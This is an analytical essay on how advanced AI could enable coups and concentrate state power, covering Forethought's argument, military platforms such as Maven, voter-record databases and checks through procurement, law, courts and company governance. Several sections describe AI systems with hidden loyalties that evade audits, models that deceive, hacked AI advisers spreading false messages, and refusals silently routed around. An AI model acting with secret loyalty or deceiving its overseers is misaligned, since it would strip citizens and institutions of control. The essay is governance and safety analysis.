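All three risk factors require AI far more advanced than anything that existed when Forethought published the argument in April 2025. Forethought has in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. AI has improved since then but is still far from that level.

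| | What systems had done by late 2026 | What the argument assumes about later ones |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing people | About 20 staff using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in exercises, though people still order the strikes | Robots and AI fully replace soldiers, officials and workers |
| Singular loyalty | Language models follow instructions, within limits that their developers train into them | AI keeps obeying one leader when his orders are plainly illegal |
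| Secret loyalty | Researchers have built simple models that hide a goal until they can act on it | A hidden loyalty survives expert audits and passes to later models |
| Exclusive access | In late June, only US organisations on a government-approved list could use Mythos 5 | A handful of people have a large lead over everyone, including their auditors |

### The chance that nobody refuses

Suppose a leader needs *N* people to carry out an unlawful order, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them comply is 0.95ᴺ. The table also shows the result for a 1 percent chance of refusing.

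| People needed | All comply if each refuses 5% of the time | All comply if each refuses 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 2,000 | Practically never | Practically never |

The targeting cell shrank from 2,000 people to 20. The smaller group would be much more likely to carry out an unlawful order without a single refusal, though nobody has suggested that its staff received one.

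The calculation's weak point is its assumption that people decide independently. Soldiers watch one another, and someone who would refuse alongside a hundred comrades may obey if he thinks he is alone. Suppose that nine times out of ten, everyone expects the order to succeed, and each person has a 0.5 percent chance of refusing. The rest of the time, they expect it to fail, and each has a 45.5 percent chance of refusing. The average refusal rate is still 5 percent, but now everyone in a group of a hundred complies 55 percent of the time, and everyone in a group of ten complies 86 percent of the time.

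Cutting the group from a hundred people to ten makes full compliance about a hundred times more likely if they decide independently, but only about 1.6 times more likely in this case. If people mostly follow each other, a large group protects a state less than the simple formula implies, so replacing most of its members with machines removes less protection.

The formula also leaves out a leader's ability to choose the ten most loyal people for the job, which lowers the refusal rate. He can replace someone who refuses, so one refusal may not stop him. But a person who tells a court or a journalist may hinder him far more than she would by only refusing to work. The calculation gives a reason to care about how many people an order needs, but it is too simple to forecast a coup.

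### Coups as a guess about who will win

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He found that success depended heavily on whether the plotters could make their victory look inevitable. According to Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh treats coups as coordination games, in which each person wants to do what everyone else is doing. He rejects the ideas that coups are battles, which the stronger side wins, or that they resemble elections, which the more popular side wins.

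Few soldiers want to fight their own comrades, so most try to join whichever side will win. Plotters therefore seize the radio station early and announce that they have already won. Davidson describes another tactic from Singh's book, in which the plotters gather the top commanders, tell them that everyone in the room supports the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence for agreement.

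Singh's theory seems to undercut Forethought's first step. If plotters never needed most of the army, replacing most of it with machines helps them less than it first appears. Davidson accepts the theory and uses it to argue that a minority is enough. A tenth of the army could seize the main buildings while the rest, unsure what their colleagues think, do nothing. He says a coup could likewise succeed if 10 percent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 percent defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. The loyal systems would act whether or not the coup looked likely to succeed.

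Software that many officers trust could also do what a captured radio station did in the coups of the 1970s. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack an AI adviser used by most of the armed forces and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. A false picture on a shared map such as Maven's could have a similar effect. But a shared platform could also help officers who opposed the coup, because, unlike a garrison listening to the radio, they could use it to find out quickly that they were in the majority.

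Singh may also underrate loyalty. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that one of the coup attempts he uses as an example failed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. The officers' loyalty mattered more there than messaging. If such officers can stop a coup regardless of what is broadcast on the radio, then replacing them with obedient software is more dangerous than Singh's theory implies.

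### Machines that obey one leader

Openly loyal AI could arrive without anyone announcing a plan to seize power. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to give them orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots obey him even when doing so is illegal.

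Today, human operators are responsible for checking that an order is lawful, so the question of whether a weapon should check hardly arises. Without operators, somebody has to decide. A robot designed to check might refuse a lawful order in battle, which is the Pentagon's complaint about trained refusals in language models, but one designed to obey every order would carry out unlawful ones. Davidson believes that an army loyal only to the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution. He is less confident that the text, which was not written with robots in mind, prohibits one.

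One objection is that no army is close to replacing its soldiers. Maven's users are people, and so are those who carry out their orders. Davidson also concedes that imagining each soldier replaced by one robot is a simplification. A real automated force would contain hundreds of AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, and it might be very hard to bring them all under one person's control.

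Forethought replies that military competition would push governments to automate quickly, and that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. It also describes a route that does not depend on the existing army, in which someone with a big lead in AI secretly designs and manufactures weapons in automated factories. This route would avoid the objection about today's forces, but it requires even more advanced technology.

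An executive coup needs less, because a leader can carry out much of it through ordinary government work. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Suppose a tax office can investigate one return in a hundred. With enough AI inspectors, it could investigate every donor to the opposition and keep sampling everyone else at the old rate. Each investigation might be legal. Human inspectors might notice the pattern and object, but Forethought worries that AI inspectors would not. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans also reflected a worry about what becomes possible when analysis takes little labor.

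After seizing power, a ruler still has to keep the country running. Davidson recalls a military government in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic one because so many parts of society were dissatisfied. If AI and robots could run the ports, offices and farms, a strike would hurt such a government much less. It might also raise most of its money by taxing AI companies instead of citizens, much as some states rely on oil revenue, and so have less reason to keep citizens content. This would require an economy that runs largely without human workers, and no country is close to having one.

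### Secret loyalties

A secretly loyal AI would appear to serve the institution that uses it while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one. Unlike a president, a company executive cannot openly claim a right to the obedience of the state's AI systems.

The executive would start with AI systems that openly obey him and have replaced many of his engineers. He would tell them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. That generation would do the same to its successors, until one of them designed software for the armed forces. The military might test that software carefully and find nothing, because the models that designed it had worked hard to make it pass. Auditors would be at a disadvantage if the company's AI was much better than theirs, or if they could not examine its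 training data and internal workings.

Forethought uses a fictional official, Nathan Reeves, to illustrate how control of a military AI platform could lead to a seizure of state power. Reeves runs a centralised American AI project in 2030. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, so he has every new system made loyal to him. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. He does this without hacking the army, because the army has deployed his systems itself.

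The paper describes building a secret loyalty into a model as very difficult with current technology. Models can deceive users about their intentions, but the deception is basic and easy to discover, and training a model to deceive takes a lot of technical work that colleagues might notice. Davidson adds that today's models behave too erratically to keep such a secret reliably. A company would also risk later exposure, because someone could keep a copy of the model and reveal the loyalty five years later with a better test.

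Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own products to stage a coup. He says this is because the weapons need soldiers, whom the state trains, and because several companies supply any one army, so they would have to conspire. AI that operates weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI developer could remove the need for a conspiracy. But the armed forces and their contractors would still review the designs, partly because they already worry about foreign spies, so he thinks the technical barrier to a coup is much higher for a company than for a president.

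Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, suggested another deterrent. An executive who has taught an AI to hide its real loyalty should wonder whether it is also hiding something from him. If he uses it to seize power, he may end up handing power to the AI. Davidson replied that the company could check for this with tests that it had never taught the model to pass. He agreed, though, that a plotter would probably need to push his AI into the armed forces faster than his rivals pushed theirs, so an executive who took this danger seriously would hesitate.

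As Maven works now, a secretly loyal model could hide a vehicle from an analyst or give a commander bad advice. But it would have to mislead the people who act on its output, and any of them might notice something was wrong. The danger Forethought describes begins when the model's output reaches a weapon without going through people first.

### Rival developers and open models

Forethought expects fewer people to control the best AI. Developers need ever more money to compete, and the first company to automate AI research might improve its models much faster than anyone else. A government could also merge the leading projects for security reasons. Inside a company, staff have access to new models months before the public, but executives could restrict the most dangerous abilities to themselves as AI replaces the researchers who now need access to those abilities.

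If several developers have similar models, though, anyone who uses one to plan a coup will face opponents with equally good advice. Open-weight models strengthen this objection, since nobody can withdraw a copy that an opposition party or a court has already downloaded. Evidence from 2026 only partly supports the objection. The open-weight Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading closed models in government tests of hacking ability, so a group with the best closed model would have had an advantage in hacking, one of the abilities that Forethought considers most useful for a coup.

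Davidson's better reply is that having capable AI does not give a group the state's authority. An opposition party might have excellent AI, but it cannot install it on the army's robots, because the government controls them. Its AI can recommend that a prosecutor drop a case, but only the prosecutor's office can legally drop it. Rival developers therefore greatly reduce the danger from exclusive access but do very little to stop a president who has made the state's own systems obey him.

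This also means that some routes to seizing power don't need all five steps. A president with a loyal robot army would not need better AI than everyone else, so that route can skip the fourth step. If every step were required, and each had a 60 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about an 8 percent chance. Exclusive access to better AI is weaker by itself. Davidson finds it unclear whether superior advice alone could produce an executive coup, and thinks the AI adviser's most obvious suggestion would be to get loyal systems installed.

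### What a shared platform adds

A platform such as Maven could make each route to seizing a state easier by combining data, putting access under one permission system and leaving one group of people to run it, but it would not be enough on its own.

| Who acts | Joined data | One permission system | One set of operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Reveals opponents in records that separate agencies used to guard | Lets one order open those records or lock out a disobedient agency | Leaves fewer officials to persuade or replace |
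| Military officials | Shows where other units are and who commands them | Can cut off the units most likely to resist | Means that a few administrators could mislead every headquarters |
| AI company leaders | Gives a secretly loyal model a view of much that the state knows | Lets one approval admit that model to many offices | May include engineers whom the company or its partners employ |

Combined data can expose officials as well as citizens. A secure system records who opens which file so that investigators can catch spies. A leader with access to those records could also see which officers had looked into his orders and transfer them before they spoke to anyone.

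The permission system would matter most during an attempt to seize power. A leader who wanted to cut off a general from ten separate systems would need the cooperation of ten sets of administrators. On a shared platform, one set could remove the general's access in minutes. If each set had ten administrators who all had to agree, and each administrator had an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance of full compliance would be about 60 percent with one set and 0.6 percent with ten.

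The general can still telephone his troops, and they know who he is. Maven gives its administrators no authority to command soldiers, and a coup requires someone to occupy the capital. Control of a platform is therefore mainly a way to find, confuse or isolate opponents. If Singh is right that coups depend on what officers believe about each other, doing this may be a large part of carrying one out.

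### Joined records on American citizens

Since 2025, the US government has been combining personal records on a large scale for domestic use. The best-documented case is SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), which Congress created in 1986 so that agencies could check immigrants' eligibility for public benefits. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration to let state and local officials use federal records to check voters' citizenship.

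The expanded system went live on 22 May 2025. It covers people born in the United States, searches Social Security records and can check voters in bulk, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*. By June 2026, at least 25 states had run at least 67 million voter registrations through it, according to AP's *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (2026).

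Other projects go further. The Justice Department has been trying to collect every state's unredacted voter file, and a later order tells Homeland Security to compile lists of voting-age citizens for each state, according to *Judge says Trump can't use Social Security data for voter roll purges* (Sneed, 2026). *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms* (Reichmann) describes the immigration agency's separate "data lake", which holds millions of Americans' Social Security numbers and biometric data, along with tax, employment and medical records.

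The government says it is helping states find noncitizens on their voter rolls, and that Congress told agencies to break down the "information silos" between them. Foretek (2026) reports in *GOP States Back Bid To Restore Voter Database Expansion* that a group of Republican-led states argued they could not carry out some of their own laws without Social Security number searches. States have a legitimate interest in accurate rolls, although investigations have found very little voting by noncitizens.

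The League of Women Voters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and five individuals sued. On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the agencies had violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. They had launched the system without the required public notice, according to MeriTalk's *Judge Blocks Trump Administration Expansion of SAVE Verification Database*. She also found that the agencies had known some of the citizenship data was unreliable, and that states were removing citizens from the voter rolls because of it.

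Naturalised citizens are especially at risk because Social Security may still list them as foreigners. The government said this affected few people, but one mistake per thousand registrations would still wrongly flag 67,000 voters.

On 4 September, the D.C. Circuit refused in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) to suspend the ruling, mainly because the government had raised its central arguments only after losing. Three weeks later the Supreme Court suspended the ruling by six votes to three. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*, the majority thought the plaintiffs' claims "likely lack merit" because federal law obliges the government to answer states' questions about citizenship. The majority relied on a 1996 statute that lets Homeland Security request such information from other agencies. Justice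 Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that the harm to even a few lawful voters outweighed any harm to the government.

The Supreme Court's order lets the system run during the appeal but does not settle whether the system is legal, according to Mint's *Trump's voter verification system returns*. A New York judge has also declined to stop the federal health department from sharing aid recipients' information with Homeland Security. The nonprofits that sued had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

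The case shows how quickly agencies can combine records they used to hold separately after one instruction from the top, though it is not a coup, and SAVE is a tool for searching records that does not need advanced AI. It also complicates Forethought's first step, because Sooknanan found that the agencies knew they were violating privacy law and went ahead anyway. The Supreme Court may well decide that they broke no law, but by her account officials' doubts did not stop the project. If officials already comply with orders they think unlawful, replacing them with AI would change less than Forethought suggests. However, people are probably more willing to approve a data transfer than to fire on a crowd, so officials' compliance here is weak evidence of what soldiers would do.

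### Whether checks act in time

States checked tens of millions of registrations in the thirteen months between the launch of the expanded SAVE system and the ruling against it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect this kind of delay to become much more dangerous. They argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while courts and legislatures kept roughly their present pace. The people in charge would then have about a tenth of the time to respond to each new development.

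Fixed schedules can cause delay. In the US, a key meeting on approving a Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the vaccine's trial results came out, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A leader with very capable AI might remove several checks on his power in the time a court needs to hear one case.

But courts can act quickly on requests for emergency relief. The Supreme Court acted on SAVE three weeks after the appeals court did, and Judge Lin blocked the ban on Anthropic within a month of Trump's order. The growing danger that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe also depends on how fast both sides move, and judges and legislators could use AI to move faster too.

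*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the more general objection that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the next. The paper is about human extinction and the permanent loss of human control, but the objection also applies to coups. People who hand authority to machines may keep the right to overrule them, have other systems to turn to, and have institutions that can reverse the arrangement. Showing that power has become concentrated therefore does not show that nobody can take it back.

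Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about concentration in the form of a single integrator, a smaller staff and joined records. Evidence that correction had failed might instead be a government ignoring a final court ruling, or officials keeping a system running after the legislature had voted to shut it down. In the SAVE case, the government went to a higher court and won a temporary order.

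Forethought argues that waiting for such evidence could leave it too late to respond, because a successful coup would remove the people who might act on it. It therefore recommends putting protections in place, such as buying military AI from several developers, before AI can meaningfully help anyone seize power. This is a good reason to prepare early even if a coup is unlikely, but it is not evidence that a coup is more likely.

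## Checks within one country

Forethought recommends buying military AI from several developers, which a purchasing office can do without new technology and, in most countries, without a new law. Other proposals would have engineers redesign the platform, legislators limit its use, or AI companies limit their own executives. Some of these measures protect citizens from the state. Others protect the state from its suppliers, and those that do this well can weaken citizens' protection from the state.

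### An exit written into the contract

A ministry that wants to be able to leave a supplier has to arrange this before signing the contract, while several bidders are still competing for it. Its purchasing officers can ask for five things, but the budget office must be willing to pay for them.

| Contract term | Lever it weakens | What it costs or makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent suppliers | Denying access, raising prices | A standby costs money, and more companies see secrets |
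| Portable data | Denying access | Open formats may lack features that the supplier's own format has |
| The right to keep or return to an older version | Changing the software | Old versions keep their security holes |
| A tested exit plan | Denying access, withdrawing staff | Exercises take officers away from other work |
| Notice before withdrawal | Denying access | The supplier will charge for the promise |

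Two suppliers are independent only if they do not rely on the same lower layer, such as the same AI model. Two integrators that both relied on Anthropic's Fable 5 would have lost it on the same evening in June 2026. To make the data portable, the contract would have to require an open format for the records, the links between them and the permission settings.

Notice may be the cheapest of these protections. In the earlier example of withdrawal leverage, a force that needed 18 months to replace its supplier would concede at most $55 million. If the supplier has to give *n* months' notice, and the force starts work on a replacement the day the notice arrives, the formula for that ceiling becomes

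*p*(*L*(*T* − *n*) + *S*).

Six months' notice lowers it to $40 million, and twelve months' notice lowers it to $25 million. Making the switch free, but without notice, would lower it only to $45 million. The figures for notice assume that the supplier keeps the service working during the notice period. The supplier's home government can also override the notice clause. Anthropic's customers got no notice in June because the US government gave Anthropic none.

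An untested plan for leaving a supplier is mostly guesswork, so a headquarters could test its plan by running on its standby system for a week each year, with the main supplier's staff out of the building. The first attempt would probably go badly, but officers would learn which data feeds and permissions the plan had missed.

### What American and British rules require

American civilian agencies already have to ask for some of these terms under *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Contracts must protect against lock-in through terms such as portable data and models, training for whoever takes over, and rights to code written for the agency. Agencies must also be able to test a system regularly on their own data, which the supplier should not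 see. That would help them notice a harmful update, since the supplier could not tune its software to the test.

The memo is weaker on software updates. It only encourages agencies to require that suppliers restore the previous version when a new one performs badly, and asks them to "consider" requiring a warning before the supplier adds new features. It also suggests favouring companies that do not use bulk pricing or exclusive discounts, because these push an agency's spending towards one seller. The US Army's agreement with Palantir gives larger discounts for larger purchases.

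The Army does not have to follow that advice for Maven. The Office of Management and Budget exempted intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for commanding military forces and almost certainly includes Maven. Congress had asked for these purchasing rules in a defence authorisation act it passed in 2022, but they leave out the systems the armed forces depend on most.

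The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which many federal agencies buy. On 19 October 2026, it put into effect a new clause for purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Contractors must give notice when the model changes, make data portable and plan for the end of the contract, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that the model must allow the government to intervene and provide a record of its steps that officials can retrieve automatically. Contractors must report a material breach within 72 hours of learning of it.

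The clause also addresses what a supplier can learn from patterns of use. It defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used AI and reveals how the government works or what it does out of public view. A burst of searches along one stretch of border would presumably qualify. But GSA left logs and metadata out of its definition of "Data Outputs", according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), so an agency that wants to own its logs as well as view them may have to negotiate ownership separately.

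If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke it, a GSA clause caps the supplier's share of the cost of removing the system at 25 percent of the affected order, FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports. The agency pays the rest, so a replacement that costs more than the cap would still discourage it from leaving. GSA issued the clause without formal rulemaking and can rescind it the same way. The clause covers only language models, so it does not apply to Maven's vision models.

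*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate drafts of the annual defence authorisation act. Both would give the Pentagon "government purpose rights" by default, which would let it share a contractor's technical data and software with another company doing government work. The House draft would apply this default to nearly everything under a contract unless the contractor proved an exception. The Senate draft would apply it only to noncommercial products. Palantir sells its software to the Pentagon as a commercial product, so the Senate draft would do little to help a rival take over Maven.

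The House Armed Services Committee also wants the Pentagon to approve and install new AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Faster approval would let the Pentagon replace a model sooner but give testers less time to find a hidden fault. None of this was law by mid-November 2026. The House had passed its bill, the full Senate had not taken up its own, and both bills expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress finishes them first, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

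Britain's Procurement Act 2023 relies mainly on disclosure. A ministry that skips competition must publish its reasons. Ministries must also publish most contracts worth more than £5 million and set at least three performance indicators for them. The Ministry of Defence's latest agreement with Palantir shows the limits of this approach. The ministry missed its deadline for publishing the contract, and none of the indicators it chose covers leaving Palantir.

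### Replaceable models behind a state-owned layer

Good contract terms do not help much if the software breaks when someone removes a model. Wei and Shu propose a platform in which companies supply models and the state owns everything around them. Suppose an analyst asks whether some vehicles near a bridge are military. The request would pass through six layers:

1. The input layer labels each image with its source and reliability.
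2. One or more commercial models study the images and answer in a common format.
3. An orchestration layer decides which models to ask, and what to do if one is unavailable or unsure.
4. A constraint layer checks the answers against the state's rules, such as a ban on strikes near hospitals, and sends doubtful cases to a person.
5. An authorisation layer stops anything from happening until a designated officer approves it.
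6. An audit layer records the model's version, the question, the rules that applied and what people decided, and lets engineers go back to an earlier version.

Because every model's output has the same format, engineers can replace one model without rewriting the other layers. The design also needs a degraded mode, so that the headquarters can keep working with a weaker model or none. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. A platform that passed this test would weaken a model supplier's power to deny access, restrict uses and change software without permission.

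A defence ministry would have to adopt the design and would need engineers to build it. In Maven today, Palantir's software performs most of the orchestration layer's functions. If the ministry hired a contractor to write a replacement, it could become locked in to that contractor instead. With a common format, the ministry would also lose any features that only one model has. The state might still depend on rented computers, too. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Pentagon requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which gives some idea of what ending that dependence might cost.

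The design could also let a small group loosen a rule for every headquarters at once and delete the evidence. Wei and Shu write about the state mostly as a single actor, but a "state-owned" layer would belong to the defence ministry and answer to the head of government. The ministry's officials would write the rules, decide who could change them and keep the records of who did.

The orchestration layer could also make a supplier's refusals irrelevant without anyone intending it. The layer needs a fallback for when a model does not answer, and an engineer would naturally treat a refusal as another failure and send the request to the next model on the list. If Claude declined to compile profiles of protesters, another model would do it seconds later, and the analyst might never know that Claude had refused.

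Engineers can reduce this danger by dividing control of the layer. Changes to the rules could require approval from two offices that report to different people. The audit layer could send a copy of every record to an inspector outside the ministry, in a form the ministry cannot edit. When a model refuses a request, the system could send the refusal to a person before trying another model. These checks would slow the system down, and an enemy who stole the inspector's copy would learn a great deal about how the army works.

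### Statutes, inspectors and courts

American limits on autonomous weapons are mostly policy, which the Pentagon can change on its own. One such policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told senators in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that such policies would change more often in future. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that his reasons included new threats and lessons from the war with Iran. Those may be good reasons, but a limit that officials can rewrite whenever it constrains them gives citizens little protection from those officials.

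In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to put the directive's main requirement into law and define it in more detail. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also track failures and near misses, and could never let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. But the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

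The Senate draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than several bills from Democratic senators. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes three of them. Adam Schiff's bill would ban using AI to profile people solely for constitutionally protected activities, such as protest. The ban would also cover help the Pentagon gives other agencies. Without that provision, a domestic agency could ask military analysts to run a search on its behalf. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require a senior official to approve certain high-consequence uses of AI, and Elissa Slotkin's would forbid autonomous systems to kill without a person's authorisation. In ChinaTalk's interview *Sen. Slotkin*, she objected to letting any one defence secretary or AI company set the rules for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

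Statutes like these restrict the government whichever supplier it uses. They cannot stop a company from withdrawing its service, although a legislature could pass a separate law requiring companies to give notice. Their main drawback is rigidity. A rule about today's weapons might forbid something that is safe five years from now, and an enemy would not have to follow it.

Someone also has to check whether the military obeys the rules. The Senate draft gives much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The president can dismiss inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, and President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. Legislators are harder to dismiss, and a committee with its own access to a platform's records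 could count, without waiting for a Pentagon report, how often staff had searched for American citizens. Such access would need strict security rules, because the records would also reveal military plans.

Courts can act within weeks, but someone has to bring a case, which is difficult when surveillance is secret and no insider reveals it. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who believed the government was intercepting their communications could not sue, because they could not show that it was. By contrast, voters could challenge the SAVE citizenship database because the government had announced it.

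Schiff's bill would protect staff who report misuse of AI and let them report it confidentially. A law could go further and protect engineers who refuse to connect a database they believe the agency has no right to use. It would have to cover contractors, because they do much of this work. Some people would refuse lawful instructions by mistake, and others would use the protection to avoid work they disliked, so the ministry would need a quick way to get a ruling on disputed refusals. These protections become less useful as platforms need fewer people, because fewer people are there who might object.

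Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which changed the prospects for legislation. Jack Reed, who helped write the bill that was the source of most of the Senate committee's language on autonomous weapons, is in line to chair that committee from January. Adam Smith, his counterpart in the House, has promised to examine contracts with private companies. The president can still veto any bill Congress passes.

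### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. If they take over work from officials, engineers could build them to refuse to break the law, as a conscientious official would. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They call an agent that will break the law for its master an "AI henchman" and think governments in particular should not use one.

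An agent built this way would check each instruction against the law before acting. If a minister told it to open a judge's tax file without legal grounds, it would refuse and perhaps alert an inspector. Developers would have to train this behaviour, and a legislature or purchasing office would have to require it, because a government that wanted agents that would break the law for it would not adopt the safeguard voluntarily. The proposal mainly addresses openly loyal AI, which the earlier discussion of coups treated as the most direct danger from a head of state. It would do less to limit a supplier's leverage, although it might stop an agent from helping its own maker break the law.

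The Pentagon says it wants AI for lawful uses only, so in theory it should have no objection, but in practice that depends on who decides which uses are lawful.

| Who interprets the law for the agent | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The government's own lawyers | They know the work and can answer quickly | They serve the officials whom the agent is supposed to check |
| The developer | It can test what the model actually does | A private company again decides what the military may do |
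| Courts | They have the authority to settle the matter | They are slow, and American federal courts do not give advice in advance |
| The agent, predicting what a court would rule | It can answer at once | It may be wrong, and courts disagree |

Government lawyers are the most likely choice to interpret the law for an AI agent, but they are the least useful check on a determined executive. In the United States, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes opinions that agencies treat as binding, and it keeps some of them secret. An agent that accepted those opinions as law would obey any order the office approved. Predicting how courts would rule is also difficult. In the Anthropic litigation, two courts read much the same record and reached opposite conclusions about retaliation.

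A sensible compromise would be for the agent to refuse only plainly illegal orders, such as firing on a peaceful crowd or falsifying an election result, send uncertain cases to someone outside the chain of command, and carry out any order with a reasonable argument for its legality. That leaves a lot of room for abuse, but human soldiers work under a similar standard. They must disobey manifestly unlawful orders, and the law generally expects them to carry out the rest.

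Even a good detector would produce many false alarms, because most instructions are lawful. Suppose a government's AI agents handle a million tasks a day and 100 of them are illegal. If the agents catch 90 percent of the illegal tasks and wrongly refuse one lawful task in a thousand, they will correctly refuse 90 tasks and mistakenly refuse about 1,000, so only about 8 percent of refusals will be justified. Reviewers who saw mostly mistaken refusals every day would soon start approving every task sent to them, and officials would demand a way to switch the refusals off.

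An agent that looks at one task at a time would also miss abuses made up of individually legal steps, such as tax investigations of every opposition donor. An auditor would have to compare many cases to catch those. The agent would not object to surveillance that is legal only because no legislator considered it.

The executive might also remove a model's training to refuse, since a government that holds the model's weights can retrain it to obey. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer that builds in refusals without the government's consent risks exclusion, though a statute requiring the refusals would protect the developer.

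### Safeguards inside AI companies

Forethought thinks a company executive would have to hide an AI's loyalty to him, so the company's internal rules matter. A developer could divide the work so that one team chooses a model's training data, another approves changes to its instructions, and a third records what everyone, including the chief executive, asks the internal models to do. An executive could then hide a loyalty only if several teams cooperated or failed to notice. The board would have to protect the third team from dismissal, and the extra approvals would slow the company relative to its competitors.

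Auditors could look for a secret loyalty in the training data and in the model's internal workings. They could also test whether the model lies in staged situations where a lie would help the suspected beneficiary. They would need access to the model's weights, which makes theft more likely. Companies have resisted giving customers that access. Under GSA's revised draft from June, contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). This is reasonable protection for a business, but it means an agency cannot count on inspecting the model itself. An outside evaluator bound to secrecy might be able to inspect it, if the company and the government both trusted the evaluator.

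A developer that gives the Pentagon a new model could also give comparable capabilities to bodies that check the executive, such as the courts, Congress's investigators and the inspectors general. A congressional staff of ten could then search millions of platform records for signs of misuse. Wider access also carries a risk, because more people could misuse the model or lose their passwords to someone who would. That risk is much smaller for a model that analyses documents than for one that is good at hacking.

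On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which adopts some of these ideas. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is to have controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from the team and the auditor. In principle, this could bring a problem to directors who do not report to the chief executive.

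The accord is one page long and voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Nothing in it makes a company keep these promises. The government appoints no common auditor, and no single test decides whether a model passes. The signatories will meet to work out standards among themselves. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

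The accord also covers less than the danger Forethought describes. Its controls focus on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without permission. It does not single out secret loyalties, though a company could choose to look for them while monitoring its models. Palantir, which connects Maven's models to its users, did not sign. The accord binds developers, not the government that buys from them, so it would not restrict a president who used a safe model to watch his opponents.

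### When a supplier was the check

In a hypothetical case, a president orders the Pentagon to find the organisers of protests against him. Staff are to connect tax, travel and phone records to a military platform, under a secret legal opinion that the search is lawful. The table compares how each measure would work in this case with how it might have worked in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

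| Measure | In the Anthropic dispute | In the search for organisers |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers and an easy exit | The Pentagon could have changed models quickly, with less reason to punish Anthropic | The Pentagon replaces any supplier that objects |
| State-owned layer | Removing Claude would have disrupted less work | One office can rewrite the rules, though an inspector's copy of the records could expose it |
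| Statute and oversight | Congress could have settled both of Anthropic's prohibitions | Staff have a law to cite, and a committee can look for the searches |
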